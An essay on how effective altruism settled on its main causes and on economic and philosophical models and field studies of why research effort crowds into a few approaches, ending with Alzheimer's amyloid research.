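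The other two causes came from communities that already existed. Peter Singer had argued since the 1970s for taking animal suffering seriously, and in 2012 members of 80,000 Hours started the project that became Animal Charity Evaluators. In 2005 Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to study existential risk, and it later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The arguments for reducing existential risk could have reached the movement in other ways, but sharing offices must have helped.

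Large donors then made the list more permanent. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave $1 million about a decade ago to a non-profit working on AI risk, and then $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. In the same year the Centre for Effective Altruism opened four funds, one for each of the three causes and one for building the movement, so that smaller donors could give without having to ask what the main causes were.

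The following rough figures for 2019 cover about $416 million in funding and the movement's most engaged members. The third column combines the two by valuing a year of work at $100,000, and the last column shows how attendees at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders thought resources should be divided.

| Cause | Money | People | Combined | Leaders' ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
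| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 3% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Movement building, rationality and choosing causes | 6% | 37% | 18% | 23% |

The default therefore depended on whether someone was offering money or work. Global health received far more money than any other cause but relatively few of the movement's most engaged people. This difference makes sense because many health workers outside the movement already do the work that its donors want to fund, while AI safety had few specialists of its own. The table also shows that leaders would have given global health less than a third of its actual share, which is evidence against the idea that everyone simply followed them. But the meeting had a high concentration of people from organisations focused on the long-term future, so the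 answers given there may not represent leaders in general.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people work on making the transition to advanced AI go well, while keeping its existing material on other problems available. Before the change, about three of the five full-time equivalents it devoted to setting priorities went to comparing causes. Afterwards, nearly all this work could start from AI. The decision matters more than a similar one by an ordinary charity would, because 80,000 Hours advises people who haven't yet chosen a cause. Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech are among those who have criticised putting everything into the top-ranked option.

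Few other organisations compare causes. In early 2025, ten of the movement's main organisations devoted the equivalent of about 222 full-time staff to setting priorities. About 89% of their time went to comparing options within a single cause, 9% to comparing whole causes, and 2% to comparing specific projects across causes. The Global Priorities Institute did about four fifths of the work comparing whole causes, and it closed later that year.

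These percentages depend on what counts as a cause. MacAskill has suggested recognising several separate causes related to AI, including the risk of AI-enabled coups and the welfare of digital minds. Comparing these would count as comparing causes on his list, but as work within a single cause on the usual list. There is also a reasonable case for comparing options only within a cause. If a chicken's welfare could matter anywhere from 1% to 90% as much as a human's, the uncertainty makes little difference to a choice between two campaigns for chickens, but it can change a comparison between chickens and people by up to a factor of 90. However, avoiding that comparison leaves the uncertainty in place, and the current division of money and people between causes then continues by default.

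Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now raises more of its money from other donors. In 2021, it stopped funding criminal justice reform and moved that work to a separate organisation, according to the Fox News article *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups*.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving greatly increased its support for global health, committing $4.5 billion over three years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The $1 billion for 2026 is more than twice what the whole movement spent on all causes in 2019, and $2 billion of the total is for malaria in 2027 and 2028. In October Coefficient also promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its investments in two other causes, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits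 future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

The increase reflects a decision about timing, not a new view that global health is more important than before. Reid explains that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to give faster. Coefficient also expects many new donors to support similar programmes soon, so it wants to fund the best opportunities while they are still cheap and help charities prepare for larger sums. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes the increase as a "temporary surge". A donor who saw only the amounts could easily conclude that Coefficient had changed its mind about which cause is best.

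Much of the expected money comes from AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This could make the movement less dependent on Coefficient, but only if the new donors make their own judgements. If they hire the same advisers and consult the same rankings, they will add money to the existing default priorities.

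A new funding platform tries to preserve differences of opinion. The blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much they would value additional money at each level of funding. Unlike a simple yes or no, the curves show how strongly each evaluator supports an applicant. Donors then choose which evaluators to follow. But the platform expected to give away only about $20 million in its first round.

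### Copying or good arguments

Effective altruists could have come to agree on three causes by copying one another's priorities or by each finding the same arguments convincing. The agreement could also arise because people who already care about those causes join the community and people who care about others stay away.

The list's origins suggest that arguments mattered. GiveWell compared several causes before it settled on global health, and the movement later accepted two more that appealed to different values and relied on much weaker data. People who only copied the early members would have stayed with global health. The large gap between how leaders thought money should be divided and how it was actually divided also suggests that members had not all adopted one view.

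The list's persistence suggests that copying and institutions also mattered. MacAskill's observation that people often work on an area without fully understanding the reasons is direct evidence of deference. Some members have complained that social pressure favors certain beliefs and employers. No fourth cause has joined the standard three since the mid-2010s, and the movement puts little effort into looking for one. One would expect this if the early choices were right, but also if the community had stopped checking them.

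The search for neglected problems in global health gives a little more evidence. Strep A infections kill more than 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria. In *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million*, a 2026 press release about a fund for Strep A vaccines, Berger says that in over a decade his organisation has rarely seen a problem so neglected for its size. Early donors had better reasons to fund malaria work, because nets are cheap and well tested, while no Strep A vaccine exists yet. Still, the case shows that a community that prizes neglected problems can take many years to act on a very large one.

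Agreement among people who have all read the same article is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each of them may have thought carefully about its argument, but if the argument contains a subtle mistake, most of them will miss it. Agreement among two hundred readers might then be little stronger evidence than one reader's opinion, even if none of them copied anyone.

An experiment could better separate these explanations. Newcomers could rank causes before seeing any published ranking, then rank them again after reading the arguments without the names of the people or organisations behind them. Those who follow arguments should move towards the usual priorities in the second ranking, while those who defer should move only when they learn who recommends what. Those who joined because they already agreed should start near the usual priorities and hardly move. Groups could also read the arguments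 in different orders, much as the song experiment gave separate markets different histories. If the groups ended up with different priorities, the order in which people in the movement came across causes probably mattered.

Existing members are harder to test, because someone may doubt a cause but stay for the job. Researchers could ask them which cause they would choose if pay, colleagues and prospects were the same in all of them. If many of them chose a cause other than the one they work on, that would suggest that lock-in matters more than belief.

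The changes of 2025 and 2026 offer another test. When 80,000 Hours moved towards AI, it gave reasons that people could also find elsewhere. If career plans changed mainly among those who follow its advice, and not among similar people who knew the same arguments, deference would be the better explanation. Coefficient's surge in global health spending is a clearer test, because the stated reasons are mostly about timing. If members now become more confident that global health is the best cause, without any new evidence about it, they will be treating the funder's spending as evidence for the cause.

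## Why individually sensible choices leave research too concentrated

Researchers can crowd into one approach without copying anyone. If they all have the same evidence and reason correctly from it, they will agree on which approach is most promising, and if each works on it, nobody works on the others. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with a story set in 1787. Antoine Lavoisier performs an experiment that lowers the support for the phlogiston theory of burning from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises the support for his own theory from 0.49 to 0.51. As the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. Each has judged the evidence correctly, but anyone in charge of the whole field would have wanted some chemists on each side while the evidence was so evenly balanced.

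A minority who pursue a theory can be useful even when the evidence seems to be strongly against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if du Toit's choice was irrational for him as an individual.

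### Six researchers and two methods

Kitcher's main model is about choosing a method for solving a problem. In a small version of it, six researchers can use method A or method B, and exactly one of the two is right. The right method is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each person using the right method has an independent one-in-two chance of solving the problem, so n people using it succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With a people on A and b on B, the group's chance of success is

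0.7 × (1 − 0.5ᵃ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ᵇ).

| People on A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 0.689 | 0.828 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.641 | 0.295 |

If all six people use A, the more promising method, they have a 69% chance of success. If four use A and two use B, the chance is 88%. The sixth person on A adds only about 1 percentage point, because five people would almost certainly find the answer if A is right, while the first person on B adds 15. The two people on B can agree that A is probably right, and working on B makes sense for them only because others are already working on A.

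Kitcher gives a general condition for dividing a group of N people. Suppose n people on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. The group should then divide when

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN,

where p₁ belongs to the better method and p₂ to the other. Division is therefore more worthwhile in a large group, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when their prospects are close. The formula treats people as divisible, so it is only approximate for small groups. In the example, two researchers should both use A, and a third should use B.

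### Diminishing returns and thresholds

Researchers who want the problem solved and can see one another's choices can reach the best split without a plan. If they arrive one at a time and each makes the choice that most raises the group's chance of success, they choose A, A, B, A, B and A, which puts four on A and two on B. If all six begin on A, one of them can raise the chance of success from 0.689 to 0.828 by moving to B, and a second can then raise it to 0.881. A third move would lower it, so they stop.

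Single-player reasoning left the ten researchers working alone when their project needed six, but it works well here because of diminishing returns. Each extra person adds less to a method than the one before, so the next person can contribute most by trying a neglected method.

This changes if B has a threshold, so that one person working on it achieves nothing but two or more have the same chance as before. The best split is still four people on A and two on B, with an 88% chance of success. But if all six are on A, one person moving to B lowers the chance from 68.9% to 67.8%. Everyone working on A is therefore now an equilibrium, even if they care only about solving the problem and know exactly what the others are doing.

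Kitcher also considers this possibility, supposing that a method's prospects improve slowly at first, rapidly once it has a critical mass of workers, and then slowly again. A community can then get stuck on one method because one person switching to the other would not improve that method's prospects enough. His remedy is a laboratory director whose staff follow when the director changes methods. In the example, a director who wants the problem solved and can move two people at once would take the group straight from 0.689 to 0.881.

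Without a threshold, though, something else must explain why a group stays on one method. The researchers may not know what the others are doing, or they may want something other than the group's success.

### When researchers cannot see one another's choices

Suppose the six must choose at the same time, with no idea how the other five will divide. If a researcher thinks any split is as likely as its reverse, so that four on A and one on B is as likely as one on A and four on B, then A is the better choice, because the methods differ only in that A is more likely to be right. All six reason this way and choose A, which gives them a 69% chance of success.

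Telling the researchers that everyone is on A may not help. Each can see that B needs people, and if all six respond at once, they will all move to B, where their chance of success is only 30%. If each instead chose independently at random, picking A about 63% of the time, the group would have an 84% chance. To reach 88%, they have to move one at a time or agree on who goes where. Research projects last for years, so people in a real field may be responding to choices that others made years earlier.

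Kitcher's conclusions depend heavily on what scientists know. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg mentions that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model and a later one by Michael Strevens. Their main objection is that both models assume scientists know how many people are working on each project and how those numbers affect its prospects. When Muldoon and Weisberg simulated scientists who knew less, the results sometimes reversed. Kitcher admits that exact probabilities are an idealisation, but replies that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method. That may be enough in a small field where people know each other. The reply is less convincing for newcomers, who often have to choose a speciality before they know who else is entering it.

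### Wanting to be on the winning side

A researcher may also want to belong to the group that finds the answer. Kitcher treats this as one version of individual rationality, in which scientists maximise the chance that the method they follow will succeed. In the example, A has a 35% chance of success with only one person working on it, while B would have less than 30% even with all six. A researcher with this goal should therefore choose A whatever the others do. All six choose A, and better information about one another's choices would not change their decisions.

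Selfish ambition can produce a better result than this. Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. If all six researchers use method A, each has an 11.5% chance of the prize, but one who switched to B would have a 15% chance, so one switches. The five left on A then have a 13.6% chance each, while a second person on B would have only 11.3%, so nobody else switches. The group's chance of success is now 83%, well above the 69% it has when everyone wants to be on the winning side.

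In larger groups, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. Of 60 researchers, 42 would choose A and 18 would choose B, although the best split is close to even. The imbalance hardly matters, because 18 people are enough to find the answer if B is right. A large majority on one method is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a problem. The loss is serious when the minority is so small that one more person would greatly improve its chances of finding the answer.

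The prize is less effective at drawing researchers to a method that needs a critical mass. If one person alone on B achieves nothing, nobody will leave A to try it alone. Even a director who could move to B with a single staff member might stay on A if both wanted only the prize, because their combined chance of winning it is 23% on A and would be 22.5% on B.

### Credit for being first

Science has a similar prize. Under its priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and others who were close to making it get little or nothing. Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule helps divide researchers efficiently among projects. It works best where a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society.

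Suppose each of the six researchers would get full credit for solving the problem, even if someone else had solved it first. A researcher using method A would have a 35% chance of credit and one using method B a 15% chance, however many people used each method, so all six would choose A. If only the first solver gets credit, each person's chance falls as more people use the same method, which gives one of them a reason to try B.

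The argument assumes, as Kitcher's model does explicitly, that people can recognise a correct answer. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), by Felipe Romero, objects that many published findings may not hold up when others repeat the work. Someone therefore has to check them, but the priority rule discourages this by giving the checker little credit. A reward that spreads researchers across new projects may leave too few to check whether the results are true.

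Credit also depends on whose result other scientists hear about. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue that the way news spreads through a community can put some researchers at a disadvantage. Someone who expects a better-connected rival to get the credit does not have the equal chance assumed in Kitcher's model, so the priority rule may divide researchers among approaches less well than the model predicts.

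Even with a fair lottery, the six researchers remain too concentrated, with five on A when four would be better. The fifth person on A has a 13.6% chance of winning the prize but adds only 2.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success. Most of that 13.6% comes out of the other four's chances of winning. On B, that person would have an 11.3% chance of the prize but would add 7.5 points.

### Races into promising areas

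This gap between what researchers can win and what they add also affects which problems they work on. Consider two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other 1.5. A researcher working alone on either problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same one solve it with probability 1/2. If both choose the more valuable problem, they produce 1.5 on average. If they split up, they produce about 1.69, so they would split up if they cared only about the total. But each expects 0.75 from sharing the more valuable problem and only 0.56 from working alone on the less valuable one, so both choose the more valuable one.

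Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, use a model of this kind to argue that competition puts too many researchers into "hot" areas, those with high expected returns. In the example, the researchers crowd together even though whoever solves a problem gets exactly its value to society. They do so because part of what each expects to win comes at the other's expense.

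Competition also uses up good problems too quickly. Suppose two researchers have two rounds to solve two problems, worth 3 and 1. In one round they produce 1.5 on average whether they split up or race to solve the better problem. Over two rounds, splitting up at first produces 2.55 and racing produces 2.5, because splitting up is more likely to leave the better problem for both to work on later. But each researcher still does better by racing, which gives an expected 1.25, than by starting on the lesser problem, which gives 0.90. Half of any benefit from leaving a good problem unsolved goes to the other researcher, and in a large field almost all of it goes to others.

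In the full model, new problems keep appearing, and researchers lose some value each time they have to move because someone has solved the problem they are working on. People keep joining a valuable problem until it is no more attractive than the least valuable one that anybody works on. If each move loses 1 unit of value and the least valuable active problem is worth 2, a problem worth 10 attracts eight people. When one of them solves it, all eight must move, so the net gain is only 10 − 8 = 2. The whole field produces no more than if everyone worked on problems of the lowest value.

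Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that competition could achieve only about 28% of what the best allocation would, given a distribution of values based on estimates for patents and a moving cost of one million. The figure falls to about 17% as the moving cost approaches zero. A lower cost draws more people into each race, so the total cost of moving them stays the same. But if moving is free and extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the bias can disappear, because everyone works on the most valuable problem and then on the next, which is also the best plan. In a version of the model where nobody moves to a second problem, the best allocation produces at most about 20% more than competition does. Any particular estimate of the loss is therefore much less certain than the claim that racing causes crowding.

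The model also assumes that returns diminish from the first researcher onwards. Hopenhayn and Squintani think their result would extend to areas that need a critical mass, but only after setting aside equilibria in which nobody enters such an area. Those equilibria are the important cases for someone worried about neglected strategies that need a critical mass.

Other economists find additional reasons why research may go in the wrong direction. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and also pursue difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. Competition can therefore make research either too cautious or too ambitious. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because a good policy would have to consider the inventions that firms could have made but didn't. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu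 focuses on differences between private rewards and social value, such as those caused by unequal profit margins or harm to third parties. Hopenhayn and Squintani deliberately leave out such differences, so the bias they find would add to the distortions Acemoglu describes.

### When a group shares results too quickly

So far we have assumed that researchers know each option's prospects from the start. In practice they learn by trying options, and a field may learn nothing more about an option once everyone has abandoned it. Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example in which sharing accurate reports makes this more likely.

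Four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one. They give the new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but each test has a 40% chance of favoring the old one. The probability that both do is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If that happens and the four share their results, their probabilities all fall below 0.5, to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and since work on the old one provides no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment a probability of 0.56 and tested it again.

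These researchers go wrong because they stop producing new evidence, even though they share all the evidence they have. This differs from an information cascade, in which people go wrong because they see others' choices without the evidence behind them.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers who tested whichever treatment they thought better and updated their beliefs after each round. When they were arranged in a ring and heard only from their two neighbors, they found the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links tended to be slower and more reliable. In a 2010 version of the model, researchers with strong initial beliefs gave the group a similar benefit, because a few bad results didn't persuade them to give up. But groups whose members were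 both stubborn and poorly connected could fail to agree at all.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations across more settings and found that sharing less helped only on difficult problems. Zollman had given the treatments success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. In groups of ten who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better rate was 0.51 and vanished at 0.525. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

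Some communities that set priorities may be in the difficult range, since they are small, get little data and compare options that are hard to tell apart. But when the difficulty comes from the options being nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. With Zollman's success rates, the worse treatment fails one extra patient in a thousand. A more worrying case is when the options differ greatly but people have only a few unreliable results to judge them by. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies before withholding information. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, and a field can demand more data before it rejects anything. Both remedies keep an option under consideration while letting everyone use all the evidence.

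Zollman's best-known historical example is also disputed. He used the history of research on stomach ulcers, which bacteria often cause, to illustrate how one influential study could mislead a whole field. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, and on the usual account, researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory for decades. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, which suggests that the field had largely dropped the theory already. They add that other examples may be hard to find, since widely shared mistakes also attract critics, and a premature rejection usually leads to controversy rather than consensus.

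These criticisms don't undermine the more general idea that groups benefit from keeping several options open for a while before settling on one. Philosophers call this transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that people's reluctance to change their minds, errors in communication, sparse networks and many other factors help groups solve problems by prolonging this diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether diversity is always decisive.

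Laboratory records may help settle how far these models apply. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) studies structural biology laboratories using nearly a million experimental trials on more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. Zhuo treats the laboratories' choices as a bandit problem, in which people learn how good each option is only by trying it. Zollman's simulated researchers face the same kind of problem, but the laboratories choose among real projects and have far more options.

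### Searching an unfamiliar field

With that many options, researchers may not know them all. In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon modelled this with a landscape in which each point is a research approach and its height is the approach's scientific value. Scientists don't know the heights at first and learn them by moving around. "Followers" favour approaches that others have already tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. In the simulations, mavericks made much more progress, and adding some to a group of followers helped the group explore. Followers tended to gather around approaches that had already been tried, which seemed to be another explanation of overconcentration.

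Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson challenged this conclusion in 2015. They found errors in the original work and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search. They also argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a group gains from mixing different kinds of searcher. Johanna Thoma objected the same year that if mavericks always do best, everyone should be a maverick and there is no reason to divide the work. She blamed this result on implausible assumptions and built another landscape model, in which groups do better when some people explore new ground and others develop their discoveries.

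The dispute leaves little support for a general rule that a field needs more mavericks. Their value depends on how much people can learn from work similar to their own and how easily they can switch to something very different. A maverick may also find a promising approach that produces nothing until several people work on it, and sending more mavericks in different directions will not supply those people.

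## What studies of scientific fields show about concentration

Models like Kitcher's predict that researchers will crowd into the most promising topics, but counting who works on what is not enough to test this. Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 200, and the number working on its most popular topic grows from 50 to 150. That topic's share has risen from 50% to 75%, but the other topics still have 50 researchers between them. The popular topic has kept researchers away from the others only if some of the newcomers would have joined them had it been less attractive.

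To show that a popular topic has crowded out others, researchers therefore need to estimate what would otherwise have happened. Crowding out is not necessarily harmful, since people may do more good on the popular topic than they would have elsewhere.

### When a leading scientist dies

A death can provide such an estimate because it removes a dominant figure from some fields but not from similar ones. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified each scientist's small subfields with an algorithm that matches papers by keywords, titles and abstracts, then compared those subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

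After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

The stars had apparently deterred these outsiders unintentionally. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on the scientist's own subject. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most cited stars, which fits this explanation.

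This is good evidence that a dominant figure can keep alternative approaches out of a subfield, but it doesn't show that the subfield took too many people from the rest of science. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether society benefits. A leader who keeps rivals out may help a young field build on shared methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

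### New ideas in large fields

A field can also neglect new ideas because its members have too much to read. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, suggests two ways this could happen. Overloaded readers may fall back on papers they already know, and new ideas may arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

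In years when a field published 1,000 papers, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. In years with 100,000 papers, the correlation was 0.74, so the ranking changed less from year to year. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. If the average number of citations per paper had stayed the same, papers in that half would have received about half as many citations as before.

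New papers in large fields were also less likely to be disruptive. A paper is disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. The percentages below are Chu and Evans's estimates, and the numbers of papers are those percentages multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
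| Number that are disruptive | 490 | 2,700 | 13,000 |
| Share that are highly disruptive | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number that are highly disruptive | 88 | 360 | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but the number of such papers still rises. A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. This suggests that extra papers add less in large fields, which is a weaker claim than that large fields produce fewer new ideas.

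It is also unclear whether size causes the pattern. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans describe an alternative in which a young field tries several directions, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because of it, so agreement on a set of classic papers leads to growth rather than the reverse. Field size still predicts the pattern after they allow for the passage of time. Experienced researchers also cite the classics more as their field grows, so the change isn't only due to new generations with different habits. But Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes.

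### Why researchers stay near familiar topics

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) used millions of articles published over 30 years to trace how biomedical researchers chose what to study. They treated knowledge as a network whose links are known relationships between molecules. Researchers mostly explored the surroundings of molecules that were already central. In the model, riskier experiments and less repetition would have uncovered the network faster, especially in mature fields.

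*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2009 study of yeast biology, took all the interactions between yeast proteins that researchers had found by 2007 and shuffled the order of discovery, keeping the number found each year the same. In the shuffled histories, the network of interactions included about 655 genes by 1995. The real network included only 390, because researchers had kept looking for new interactions among genes they already knew.

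Neither comparison establishes how much the caution slowed progress. Researchers may return to a well-known gene because it matters more for disease, or because they already have the tools to study it. This choice will look like a mistake if progress is measured by counting every link equally. But habit and ease of access probably influence the choice too. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that researchers combine facts into new discoveries more often when the original papers were close together in the citation network.

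Tools can also attract people to the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They used a second model to map the papers so that similar ones were close together, then measured how much of the map equal-sized samples covered.

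The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results. Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues found that the topic's popularity and funding explained little of the narrowing, and that AI papers clustered where data were plentiful.

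The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline in the ground covered by science as a whole. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If they were additional to the work scientists would have done anyway, they could be narrow without displacing anything. Most of the data also come from older machine-learning methods, and Hao and colleagues call their results for recent generative AI preliminary. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of AI from other differences between scientists who use it and those who don't.

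### What it costs to change direction

Several studies suggest that researchers find it hard to change topics. Crowding can therefore do lasting harm, because people may stay in a crowded topic even after they notice a better one.

Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He used data on which scientists applied, and how closely the topic matched their earlier work, to estimate how much money a scientist would need to expect before changing direction. For a 30% change, which is common in the data, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives an estimate of roughly $4 million, more than NIH awards through any of its usual grants. Similarity to past work affected the decision to apply far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that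 being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also measured the grants' effects by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work moved closer to the topic NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years. A funder may therefore have to keep paying if it wants researchers to stay on the topic.

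The $4 million also pays for research, so it is not all lost. In the published article, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers concludes that targeted grants may attract scientists productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

Researchers stay in their fields partly because work far from their specialty tends to do worse. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' previous work. The further researchers moved, the less likely their work was to have a high impact, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when events pushed researchers to move, such as the retraction of a paper they had relied on, which suggests that the penalty doesn't arise only because weaker researchers move more often.

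Knowing someone in a new area seems to help scientists move into it. Tripodi, Chiaromonte and Lillo (2020), in *Knowledge and Social Relatedness Shape Research Portfolio Diversification*, examined the publications of more than 100,000 physicists between 1977 and 2009. Most had worked in no more than five of 68 subfields. A physicist was more likely to work outside their specialty if they had a co-author who specialised in the other subfield, especially when the two subfields had little in common. However, a physicist who has already decided to move may look for such a co-author, so the collaboration could be a result of the move as well as a cause.

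The difficulty of switching topics makes early choices more important. A newcomer can still choose between a crowded topic and an empty one with little loss, but someone with ten years' experience in the crowded topic may be right to stay, even if the field would be better off had they started elsewhere.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

People who worry about concentration in science often point to research on Alzheimer's disease. The brains of people with the disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that this build-up starts the disease and leads to the other damage. The hypothesis became the field's default priority. Companies spent the next three decades testing drugs against amyloid, and most of the drugs failed.

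In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the health publication *STAT* that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease had held back the search for a cure. Researchers who studied other possible causes, including infections, told her that journals had rejected their papers and funders had turned down their grant applications because their work did not fit the dominant view. Several said colleagues had warned them to include amyloid in their proposals.

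These accounts deserve some weight because many people independently described similar experiences. But every field has researchers who believe reviewers unfairly rejected good work, and some of the rejected proposals may have been weak. A stronger test would follow Myers's approach and compare how reviewers treated equally good proposals, some about amyloid and some not.

Funding figures don't settle the matter either. The journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that NIH was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mentioned amyloid, around half its total for Alzheimer's. That share may overstate the concentration, because a project can mention amyloid without testing the hypothesis. The total had also grown from about $0.6 billion for Alzheimer's and related dementias in 2015, so the half that did not mention amyloid was more than twice the entire 2015 budget.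 The complaint is more plausible for the years before this growth, when a grant for one idea was more likely to come at the expense of another.

Piller's article also described signs of image manipulation in an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid beta. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. It may have misdirected work on that form, but the main support for the wider hypothesis came from genetics. Inherited mutations that affect amyloid beta production can cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and a rare variant that reduces production protects against the disease.

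Drugs that remove amyloid have since had some success. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023) tested lecanemab in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease and measured their dementia on an 18-point scale. Over 18 months, people who took the drug worsened by 1.21 points, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those who took a placebo. A trial of a second drug, donanemab, found 29% less decline on the same scale. American regulators fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, which are occasionally fatal. Doctors also disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of about half a point.

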